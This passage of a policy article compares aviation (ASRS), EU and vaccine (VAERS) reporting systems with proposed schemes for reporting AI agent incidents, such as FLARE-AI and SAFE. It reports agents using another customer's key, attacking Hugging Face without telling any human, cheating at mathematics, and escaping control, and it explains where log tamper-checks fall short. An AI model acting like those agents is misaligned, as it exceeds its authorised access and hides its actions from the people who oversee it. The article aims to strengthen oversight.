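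Timing is harder to coordinate. Twelve companies will finish their repairs on different dates, and the first to announce a repair may reveal the flaw to people who then attack the others. The Disclosure Coordination Center would have set a common date. FLARE-AI has a field for the reporter's publication plans, but nobody settles disagreements about them unless the reporter selects a coordinator such as CERT/CC and it accepts the case.

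Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was another of the 34 authors, told Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful but raised two concerns. The first is a flood of reports, many of them not serious. Sending each report to several recipients makes this worse, because every recipient has to review it. If 500 worthless reports each go to eight recipients, and each recipient spends half an hour on every report, they lose a total of 2,000 hours. HackerOne's reports rose by 22% in one quarter, according to Ng, and it now has AI agents close obvious spam and duplicates. FLARE-AI's recipients will probably need a similar filter, and each will have to run its own unless they agree to share one.

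She is also concerned that a reporting scheme needs a credible and authoritative organisation behind it. Without one, a report sent to many recipients can easily go unaddressed, because a developer that knows 11 others received it may assume that one of them is investigating. An incident database can record the flaw but can't repair it. Longpre and colleagues don't say which recipient should take the lead. Members of the group advised on a bill in Congress that would have a federal agency keep a central database of flaws, but a database doesn't make any particular company act.

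The form could let the reporter name one lead recipient, who would have to acknowledge the report and tell the reporter which other recipient was working on a fix. CERT/CC is the obvious candidate for flaws that affect several companies, but it can decline a report, and the reporter would need to know if it did.

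## Aviation and vaccines: a confidential system and an open one

Since 1976, American aviation has had the kind of authoritative recipient that Chowdhury asks for. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which keeps their identities confidential. The American system for reporting vaccine safety problems, set up in 1990, works in nearly the opposite way. Anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination, and the government publishes the reports online before anyone knows whether the vaccine caused the problem.

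### Why NASA collects the reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

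The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect such accounts, but it can also fine pilots and suspend their licences. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself if it wanted a reporting system, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA came to agree. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the agency's admission that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme.

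The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA paid for it and provided the incentive to report, while NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, ran it.

### A report's path through NASA

A pilot needs about half an hour to fill in the ASRS form. The identification strip at the top holds her name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their reports into one record. They can also phone a reporter to clear up anything unclear, a step known as call-back.

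The analysts are active and retired pilots, and retired controllers and mechanics. NASA doesn't let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

They then remove everything that could identify the people involved. NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it to the reporter as a receipt, and keeps no copy. It later destroys the original report too. The report is confidential at first and later anonymous even to NASA, which can't leak or hand over a name it no longer has. But once NASA has returned the strip, nobody can ask the pilot follow-up questions.

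When a report describes a hazard that an organisation could fix, NASA sends that organisation an alert without names. After one alert in 2023 about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts were inconsistent and arranged a correction. NASA can't order such changes. NASA's *Program Outputs* describes an alert as passing on an "allegation" for people in authority to investigate.

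That investigation is the only verification most ASRS reports could get. The FAA warns people who use the data that nobody investigates reports outside the alert process, and that even senior pilots misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

The last step is publication in a public database. Fewer than 20% of reports get that far, according to the FAA's undated *Business Rules*, because analysts pick the ones worth detailed study. So the confidential system also publishes unverified reports. They do little damage because readers can't identify the airline or pilot. Until 1995 the published records also left out the aircraft's make and model. They now include them, presumably because a fault in one type of aircraft matters to everybody who flies it.

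ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to justify the paperwork, NASA expected about 126,000 a year, including 107,100 that airlines would forward from their own reporting schemes. So for about 85% of reports, the employer would see an account before NASA does. NASA's independence matters most to the people who submit the other 15%, who write to NASA directly and may have no company scheme to use.

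Processing the reports costs around $3 million a year, or about $24 each. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, roughly one for every 246 reports.

### What the immunity covers

The incentive to report is limited immunity from punishment. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who broke a rule faces no fine or licence suspension if four conditions hold.

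- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.
- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It involved no crime, no accident, and no sign that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The FAA can still record that she broke the rule. It can't use her report against her, but it may learn of the violation another way, such as from a radar record, and then she needs the stamped strip. Reports of crimes and accidents aren't protected, and NASA sends them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

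Lawyers have argued over what "inadvertent" means. Rotor & Wing International calls *Ferguson v. NTSB*, a 1982 appeals court case, the longtime "gold standard" on the question. The court held that an act is inadvertent if it does not result from a purposeful choice. Mishearing an altitude would be inadvertent under that test, but knowingly skipping a check to save time would not.

*NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (Gilbert, 2007) explains that only the person named on the strip gets immunity, even if a pilot writes on behalf of both themselves and their first officer. NASA has received such joint reports, but it prefers separate ones because two people give a fuller picture of an event than one.

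It is hard to measure how much the immunity increases candour, since nobody has run ASRS without it for comparison. People have sent ASRS more than 2.3 million reports, many admitting their own mistakes, and the union's refusal to report to the FAA suggests that the agency would not have received most of them. But some pilots may file mainly to protect themselves. The FAA acknowledges this, though it believes the practice is becoming less common.

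### Europe's duty to report

The European Union makes reporting of serious safety events compulsory and also protects the reporter. Regulation 376/2014, which took effect in November 2015, lists the people who must report, including pilots, mechanics and controllers. They have 72 hours to tell their organisation, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Anyone else may report voluntarily. If the organisation finds a real or potential safety risk, it must send the authority its first analysis within 30 days of the report and normally its final one within three months.

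The regulation protects reporters by keeping personal details out of the national databases. It also bars governments from prosecuting unintentional violations that they learn of only through a report, unless national criminal law requires it. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. The American immunity binds only the FAA, so it does not protect reporters from their employers.

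### Near misses at Reagan National Airport

The limits of voluntary reports became clear on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In *Pilots had reported near-misses with helicopters at Reagan National Airport*, Tolan, de Puy Kamp and colleagues searched the public ASRS database and found 23 near collisions there between passenger planes and helicopters since 1988. In April 2024, a pilot had reported a helicopter about 300 feet below his plane and asked for better separation.

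The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had more complete records of the traffic. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, counts 348 encounters within 500 feet between planes and helicopters on two routes near the airport from January 2018 to February 2025. The two counts can't be combined into a reporting rate because they cover different years and use different definitions, crews may not see a helicopter at night, and analysts leave most reports out of the database. The FAA also advises against using ASRS reports to determine trends.

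To measure how often events happen, researchers have to look for them instead of waiting for reports. NASA once tried this by surveying pilots. According to the National Academies, its team drew names from the FAA's register of licence holders and aimed to complete 8,000 interviews with airline pilots. However, reports alone come close to a full count of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of them, probably because these collisions, unlike near misses, leave evidence on the plane.

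The FAA had warnings about the helicopters. FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB found 15,214 close-proximity events near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 in a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time. According to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, investigators told the board that the FAA had mostly reviewed such events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and so missed the pattern. Staff feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA did not act on recommendations from its own local controllers.

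### How the vaccine system works

Two American health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). It collects reports of adverse events, which are any health problems after a vaccination, whatever caused them. A pilot can usually describe what went wrong in her cockpit, but a father whose son has a seizure two days after a vaccination knows only that one event followed the other. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term when it recommends adverse event reporting for AI.

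Patients, parents, doctors and lawyers can file a report. Health workers must report certain events by law, and manufacturers must report every adverse event they learn of. Staff accept reports without first deciding whether the vaccine caused the event, and they ask for medical records when an event is serious. Anyone can download the reports, which leave out the patient's name but include the vaccine's maker and usually the batch. Visitors must first acknowledge a warning that a report doesn't prove the vaccine caused the event, and that the information may be incomplete or wrong.

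| | ASRS | Regulation 376/2014 | VAERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone, voluntarily | Listed professionals must, others may | Anyone; health workers and makers must report some events |
| Who sees the report | NASA, then the public in selected cases, without names | The organisation and the authority, but not the public | The public, without patients' names |
| Who checks it | Mostly nobody, unless NASA issues an alert | The organisation, under the authority's supervision | CDC and FDA staff, for serious events |
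| What the reporter hears | The stamped strip and sometimes a call | What the organisation did about the event | A report number and sometimes a request for records |

### Finding a signal

Analysts can't work out from reports alone how risky a vaccine is, because they don't know how many events went unreported. But they can check whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of a vaccine's reports. Such an excess is called a signal, and it is a reason to investigate further.

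One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a hypothetical database contains 2,000 reports, 200 about vaccine A and 1,800 about all other vaccines.

| | Reports of a blood clot | Other reports | Total | Share with a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 8 | 192 | 200 | 4% |
| All other vaccines | 18 | 1,782 | 1,800 | 1% |

The ratio is 4% divided by 1%, or 4. If clots made up the same share of reports for every vaccine, vaccine A would have only 2.6 of the 26 clot reports. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed three tests for a signal: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. It is about 10 here, so vaccine A passes all three tests.

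Vaccine A can have a ratio of 4 without quadrupling the risk of a clot. It might go mainly to older people, who have more clots anyway. News coverage can also raise the ratio. If 12 more people read about the clots and report their own, vaccine A has 20 clot reports out of 212, and the ratio rises to 9.4 although the vaccine is no more dangerous. If vaccine A's reports of every kind double instead, the ratio doesn't change, because the share with a clot stays at 4%.

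In 1999 the CDC recommended suspending RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, after VAERS had received just 15 reports of infants with intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy et al., 2001) then compared 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 who didn't, and estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. The reports had suggested a link, but testing it took a study with a comparison group. The maker had withdrawn the vaccine by the time that study was published.

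### How much goes unreported

Researchers have measured under-reporting to VAERS in several ways, and the rate depends heavily on the type of event. *Enhancing Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Verstraeten et al., 2001) compared the RotaShield reports with cases that investigators had found independently. It used the overlap between the two lists to estimate the total number of cases, including those missing from both, and concluded that VAERS had received about 47% of the total.

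Rosenthal and Chen (1995), in *The Reporting Sensitivities of Two Passive Surveillance Systems for Vaccine Adverse Events*, compared numbers of reports with rates known from other studies. VAERS had received reports of roughly seven in ten polio cases caused by the oral vaccine, but fewer than one in a hundred rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Miller and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for anaphylaxis and for Guillain-Barré syndrome*, found that VAERS captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine.

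Opponents of vaccination often use a single figure of 1% instead. It comes from a report that Lazarus and colleagues wrote for the government in 2010 about software that searched patients' records for possible reactions. They remarked in the introduction that, in general, fewer than 1% of vaccine adverse events get reported, but this was not a result of their study. Some people therefore multiply the number of deaths in VAERS by 100. This assumes that a reporting rate that might be right for rashes also applies to deaths, and that the vaccine caused every death.

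### False reports and what publication does

Around 2004, Jim Laidler, an American doctor, tested VAERS by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. By his account, the report went into the database, and someone from VAERS later called to ask his permission to delete it. A more plausible false report might have stayed in the database.

Reports filed with a motive are a more serious problem. Goodman and Nordin (2006), in *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Reporting Source*, searched the public data for reports connected with lawsuits. These reports had grown in number and made up most of those that mentioned thimerosal, a preservative that some parents blamed for autism. Anyone who plotted them over time would have mistaken an increase in litigation for an increase in danger. The study was possible because the data were open to researchers outside the two agencies.

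The warning on the website doesn't stop the reports from affecting people. *Can the vaccine adverse event reporting system be used to increase vaccine acceptance and trust?* (Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues, 2016) describes an online experiment about the vaccine against human papillomavirus. Some participants read the standard information sheet, others also learned how VAERS works, and a third group also read actual reports of deaths and disabilities. The third group became less willing to accept the vaccine and trusted the CDC less, although most of them thought that the vaccine had caused few or none of those events.

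Corrections don't always reach the public either. Block (2023), in *Is the US's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System broken?*, reported that the public database held only the first version of each report, while later updates went into a separate database that outsiders couldn't see. Readers therefore got the least reliable version, and nobody outside could tell how well the staff followed up.

When staff follow up, many reports are confirmed. Oster and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, examined 1,991 reports of heart inflammation and confirmed 1,626 of them, or 82%, compared with about 15% of the reports to curl's team. The vaccine reports start from better evidence because a diagnosis usually comes from a doctor with test results. Confirming the illness did not establish whether the vaccine had caused it, so the researchers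 also compared the number of cases with the rate expected without vaccination.

### Whom immunity would protect

An AI agent has no licence to lose, so immunity like the FAA's would not benefit it. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to be what kept the agents that attacked Hugging Face from reporting, since most never considered telling a human. But the operator and the developer decide whether an agent may send reports at all, and they have a lot to lose, so immunity for agents' reports would have to protect those two parties.

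The FAA's terms are a poor fit for incidents involving AI agents. Birch's agent chose to use Cedar's key, so its act was not inadvertent under the *Ferguson* test, though Birch's managers may have known nothing about it. A rule based on the agent's choice would exclude nearly every incident worth reporting, but one based only on the managers' intentions would excuse a company that never supervised its agents. A fairer rule might protect an operator that neither ordered the behaviour nor ignored earlier signs of it.

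The five-year condition suits a pilot who rarely makes mistakes, but a company with thousands of agents could fail to meet it within weeks. The rule could instead grant immunity once for each flaw, so that an operator that reported a problem but didn't fix it would lose the protection if it happened again.

The 10-day period raises a subtler problem, because it starts when the person "should have been aware". Birch's log has contained the evidence since the night of the event. If the period started when any agent read the relevant lines, companies would have a reason to keep agents away from their logs. It would be safer to start it when an agent or a monitoring tool brings the event to a person's attention.

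The exclusion of crimes may be the hardest term to adapt. Getting into someone's files with a key nobody gave you can be a crime, and it is unclear whose intent would count when an agent does it. If the recipient had to forward such reports to prosecutors with the names attached, as NASA must, Birch's lawyers would advise it not to report. A private hotline such as Greenblatt's can promise confidentiality but not immunity, since it has no penalties to waive, so only a government could offer both.

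### Why the number of agents' reports says little

NASA's 126,000 reports represent about 63,000 hours of people's time, at half an hour each. Someone thought each event was worth that time, or at least worth telling an employer about. An agent spends seconds on a report and gives up nothing, so a thousand reports from agents may reflect a single change to their instructions. Even at NASA, the number of reports depends partly on how easy they are to file. ASRS began with about 400 reports a month and now usually gets more than 10,000. Automatic transfers from airlines probably explain much of the growth.

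Signal detection would help somewhat. In the example, vaccine A could stand for the model that Birch's agent runs on, and the clot for an agent's use of a key nobody had granted it. If agents start reporting everything twice as often, the ratio stays at 4. But if fifty copies of one agent all report the same stolen key, the model has 58 such reports out of 250, and that one event raises its ratio to about 23. The recipient would first have to combine reports of the same event, as NASA's analysts do.

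AI companies could also use their logs to estimate how often incidents happen, which airlines and doctors mostly can't do. An operator has logs of its agents' uneventful days as well as the bad ones, so it could pick 1,000 tasks at random, have people read those logs, and count the incidents, much as NASA's survey approached pilots at random. Voluntary reports can't supply this rate, however many there are.

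### Calling back an agent

An analyst can phone a pilot a week after a flight and ask what she remembers, but an AI agent may have no memory of a task once its session ends. The operator can show the log to a new copy of the agent, but that copy knows only what the log contains. Its answers may sound like memories, but it is piecing events together from the log.

Call-back therefore depends on what the operator stored. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what investigators need after an attack on an agent, including its message history, the tools it used, and what it read from and wrote to its memory. The EU's AI Act provides for keeping logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short when an attacker plants something that takes effect much later. The Act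 also doesn't specify that the logs must cover memory or tool use.

Keeping the log for six months would be long enough if the recipient worked as quickly as NASA and the operator knew to keep it. The identification strip on an agent's report could carry a session number and the name of a contact person instead of a pilot's address. The recipient would return the strip to the operator, so that the operator knew which session's log to keep and had proof that it had reported. After the call-back, the recipient would delete its own copy so that it had no names to leak.

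### Alder's report in both systems

If the agent's report and the engineer's login notice went to a recipient modelled on ASRS, the same analysts would receive both. They could notice the matching times and combine the two into one record. An analyst would call the engineer, who could look up the log lines and send them with Cedar's folder names removed.

Cedar's key still works, so five working days is too long to wait, and the analysts would have to treat the report as urgent. De-identification might also fail to hide the source. NASA can tell an airport about a bad marking without saying who noticed it, but an alert to Cedar has to specify which key to cancel, and Cedar could then guess that the warning came from Alder. The engineer would probably accept that, but the analysts should ask her before they send the alert.

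Alder's report would not protect Birch, because the immunity covers only the person or company named on the strip. Birch would have to send its own report within 10 days, and would do so only if it trusted the recipient not to treat the matter as a crime. Birch's report could explain how the agent got the key, which nobody at Alder knows. Months later, the public database might contain a paragraph that describes an agent using another customer's key and names the model but none of the three companies.

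A recipient modelled on VAERS would publish both reports soon after they arrived, with a warning that neither proved anything. The entry would name the AI model, as VAERS names the vaccine, but not Birch or Cedar. Other operators could check their own logs for the same behaviour within days instead of months. But some readers would post the entry as proof that the model steals files, whatever Birch later showed.

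An open system would also accept the engineer's login notice. If analysts later found forty similar notices from customers of the same tool, they might ask Alder to look at its log.

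## SAFE: a proposed confidential exchange between companies

Companies whose agents break into other people's systems have mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. Under the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), they would report these incidents in confidence to a common body, which would compare them and pass on the lessons. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed the exchange on 4 August 2026. Its backers say they modelled it on NASA's aviation reporting system, but no public body like NASA would run it, and companies that report would get no immunity.

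The chip maker Nvidia announced the alliance in late July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting of the SAFE guidelines. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft as a request for comments, so anyone can suggest changes before it is final.

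### What members would have to report

The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers to take part. Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

Members would agree to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator starts to suspect the probing isn't allowed. They would also report certain near misses.

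All three concern security, so the scope is much narrower than FLARE-AI's. A member wouldn't have to report a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions. It probably wouldn't have to report agents that cheat at mathematics, as Google DeepMind's did, because those agents touched nobody else's system.

Within that scope, the draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a company must report even if it thought the target was only a simulation. Anthropic had disclosed such a case shortly before the draft, on 31 July, when it said its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. SAFE can ignore intent because, unlike the FAA, it has no penalty to waive.

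Jacob Krell, who works on AI security at Suzu Labs, expects near misses to be the most valuable part of the exchange. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*) that nobody publishes an account when an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it, although other companies running similar agents need to know. If Cedar's storage had rejected the key, Birch would have had the same problem with its agent, but Cedar would have had no reason to complain.

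### The deadlines and what becomes public

Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report these deadlines from the draft:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days, where appropriate | Publishes a preliminary factual report |
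| 90 days | Provides an update on the repairs |

The first line is an improvement on the hotlines, FLARE-AI and ASRS, which can all receive an excellent report about Cedar's files without the reporter having any duty to tell Cedar.

The 30-day publication provision is weaker than it looks because publication is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company that fears a lawsuit can nearly always find a legal constraint. The company also writes the public report itself, whereas at NASA, analysts choose what to publish and remove the names first.

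SAFE would also publish its own material. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists reusable tests, reference configurations, incident response advice and detection rules as possibilities. Detection rules are patterns that security software can look for. For example, a rule might flag any agent that presents a key issued to a different customer. Other companies could use that rule without learning anything about Birch.

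In *Safe for Whom?*, published by CircleID, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, asks who will judge whether a finding is safe to publish. He proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default, with narrow exceptions that are documented, reviewable and time-limited. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers but would not be the sole judge. The same rule would suit a hotline's public flag.

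### What has happened to the draft

SAFE still appears to be a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. By late November, there was no sign of a final text, a launch date or a first report.

The alliance was still growing in October, when Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said the Linux Foundation was vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of companies to join, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still not members. But OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter in support of open-source AI that led to the alliance, so they may share some of its aims.

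Voluntary reporting would limit the information SAFE receives. If the exchange had existed in July, Hugging Face could have reported the break-in as its victim and sent its own server records. But OpenAI held the records of the attacking agents' instructions, reasoning and actions, and it would have had no duty to send anything.

### The agent's flight recorder

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that he thinks of an agent's harness as its flight recorder. The harness is the software around the model. It passes the model its instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results, so it can record nearly everything the agent does.

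Boitano's comparison merges two parts of aviation that work separately. NASA's analysts rely on pilots' written reports and phone calls with them. Accident investigators such as the NTSB are the main users of flight recorders, and they have legal power to obtain them. SAFE would ask for the kind of evidence accident investigators use, but as a voluntary scheme it could not compel companies to provide it.

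The evidence would help a great deal, because a short account of what an agent did rarely explains why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors, such as training data, come from how people built the agent. Contextual factors, such as a planted instruction, come from its surroundings. Cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request, are mistakes the agent makes as it works. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

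At Birch, each group leads to a different repair.

| Kind of cause | What might have happened | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model tends to use any key it finds | The exact model version, its documentation and access for repeated tests |
| Context | Cedar left the key in a shared folder, or a planted message told the agent to use it | Every file and message the agent read, and how Alder's tool handles keys |
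| Cognition | The agent took Cedar's folder for one of Birch's | The agent's written reasoning and its actions in order |

Birch could fix the third cause with clearer folder names, but the first would remain, and other companies running the same model would still be exposed.

The draft's list of evidence covers much of this. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* counts nine categories, including prompts, tool calls, the agent's identity and permissions, and human approvals. Pustozerova and colleagues would also want the record of the agent's memory.

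Birch may not have all the evidence. If it rents its model, the developer knows how it trained the model, and some developers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. An investigator who wanted the full reasoning would then have to ask the developer. The best-known developers are outside the alliance and could refuse.

TinyFish's subtler objection to the list is that specifying the evidence also determines which events anyone can see. An incident that left no prompts or traces may never count as one. This would matter at Alder, which has only a few lines from a file-transfer log, while the prompt and reasoning are at Birch. SAFE should therefore require the full list from the agent's operator but accept whatever evidence a bystander has.

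### Checking that nobody changed the log

A harness usually runs on the operator's own computers, so the company under investigation controls the evidence, whereas a flight recorder is hard for an airline to edit.

Cryptography offers a cheap partial remedy called a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one letter of the text produces a different code. The harness gives each log entry a code calculated from that entry and the code before it:

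code of entry *n* = H(code of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

Here H is the hash function. If somebody at Birch rewrites entry 40, its code changes, and so does every code after it. Birch could hide the edit by recalculating the rest of the chain, unless it had already given a later code to someone else. Suppose Birch sends SAFE its latest code every hour. The codes reveal nothing useful about the log's contents. After an incident, Birch hands over the log, and SAFE recalculates the codes and compares them with the ones it received. A mismatch means someone altered, added or removed an entry after Birch sent the code.

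The chain protects entries only after the harness has written them, so it wouldn't detect false entries like those in the Hugging Face transcripts. It also wouldn't detect an edit made within the hour, before the next code goes out.

A record from a different system covers some of these gaps. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores describes how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba dealt with an escape by its ROME agent. After a firewall alert, the team at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. The team had to match the times in the firewall's records with the agent's traces to find out that its own agent was responsible. An outsider could match Alder's log with Birch's in this way only if both systems had accurate clocks. Ideally, both would also store the number that the tool assigns to each request. Without that number, an investigator could struggle to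 tell apart two of Birch's agents that used the tool in the same second.

### What companies would give away

The complete log of an agent's day contains far more than the incident. Birch's log might include customers' messages, employees' names and contracts the agent had read. It would also show how Birch writes the agent's instructions and which tools it has connected, information competitors would want. Several of the companies drafting SAFE sell security products, and early knowledge of how agents fail would help them sell more.

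The draft's list also includes credentials, meaning the keys and passwords that an agent used. Investigators need to know which key Birch's agent presented, but an exchange that stored working keys from a hundred companies would be an attractive target for thieves. Birch could keep a hash of the key instead, which would let Cedar confirm the match without anyone sharing the key itself.

When Tech.eu's reporter asked whether members would really share with rivals, Weatherford acknowledged that someone will always ask whether sharing is best for their company, but he pointed to the number of members as a sign of commitment. However, a company commits to much less by joining than by opening its logs, and it can learn from other members' reports without sending any of its own.

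One well-explained incident could prevent the same failure at many companies, a benefit large enough to justify some drawbacks. But SAFE doesn't need to hold the logs to provide it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan distinguish between what a report should include and what companies should keep and show to investigators on request. Under SAFE, the four-day report could contain a summary, while the full log stayed at Birch for an investigator to read there. Wijk and colleagues worked in a similar way at OpenAI's offices. This approach is slower, and Birch could still limit what the investigator saw, but a break-in at SAFE would expose summaries instead of a hundred companies' logs.

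### How closely SAFE follows aviation

NASA is a public agency that can't punish pilots and sells nothing to airlines. Under SAFE's draft, governance would be independent and no single vendor would control the findings. The Linux Foundation also has long experience of getting competitors to work together. But technology companies supply much of the foundation's money, and several vendors with similar interests could still control the findings together.

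Accascina notes that the proposal includes no international public institution. He compares SAFE with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses. The American government began handing that work to the private sector in 1998, and he reckons the arrangement lacked international legitimacy until 2016. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. That would make SAFE more legitimate, but Birch's lawyers would still worry about the company's rivals. An established recipient such as CERT/CC would come closer to NASA's position.

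Even without a vote, a regulator with an observer's seat may also discourage companies from reporting, as the FAA discouraged pilots. Observers should probably see only information that SAFE has already de-identified.

The most serious gap is legal protection. Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, and TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* argues that it therefore lacks the main thing that makes pilots candid. The alliance is relying on the habit of sharing information in cybersecurity, and an Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But that habit developed mostly around attacks by outsiders, where the company warning others is itself a victim. Under SAFE, Birch would be reporting what its own agent did to somebody else.

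Suppose, using invented figures, that Birch expects to pay $200,000 in claims and legal fees if it reports the incident, and $1 million if it keeps quiet and someone finds out. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. In this case it probably is, because Alder's tool recorded the access. For a near miss that only Birch's log recorded, the sums would be smaller, but if their ratio is the same, the threshold is still 20%, and the real chance of discovery may be close to zero. Protection that cut the cost of reporting by 90% would lower the threshold to 2%. Without it, companies have the least reason to report near misses like this one, which Krell thinks are the most valuable events to report.

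The legal risk that a company weighs when deciding whether to describe its own failures in writing grew during the autumn. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over 80 incidents in which the company had lost control of its AI systems, including the attack on Hugging Face.

The federal government may offer some help. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing a think-tank newsletter, reports that the White House's AI task force recommended that federal agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The recommendation mainly concerns companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, so Cedar might benefit more than Birch. It also wouldn't stop California or Cedar from suing. A 2015 law that supports sharing information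 about digital threats was due to expire in December, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

There is a good case against generous protection. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* opposes a proposal by some senators to limit technology firms' liability and the states' power to enforce the law against them. If Birch could escape every claim by filing a report, Cedar would bear the cost of Birch's carelessness. The FAA offers narrower protection, giving up only its own penalties. An AI regulator could likewise waive a fine for a prompt report and leave Cedar free to claim compensation.

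SAFE also differs from ASRS in who can file a report. Accascina once reported himself to NASA for entering controlled airspace after another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction. An engineer at Birch who made a similar mistake couldn't report it to SAFE herself, because her company would be the member and her managers would decide what to send. Independent researchers could take part, but few would know what happened inside Birch.

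Neither system has much power to compel reports. ASRS is also voluntary, but aviation has other ways to detect incidents. Flores points out that controllers can see aircraft on their screens whether or not a pilot reports anything. No comparable system tracks AI agents. Channel NewsAsia notes that AI companies often disclosed this year's breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. A four-day deadline doesn't speed up reporting if a company hasn't checked its logs. If SAFE discovered that a member had withheld a report, it could expel the member, but that company would then have no duty to report at all.

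Flores asked what SAFE could offer in place of immunity and enforcement. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least give the industry the common system of record it now lacks. This is a fair but modest claim. For now, SAFE is more like an airline trade association's safety committee than like ASRS.

### MITRE's earlier exchange

The idea of companies sharing AI incidents in confidence predates the alliance. In October 2024 the non-profit MITRE launched an AI incident-sharing scheme with more than 15 companies. Anyone could submit an incident, and MITRE would share an anonymised version with a trusted group of members. The scheme had an established host outside the industry and a working submission form, both of which SAFE still needs.

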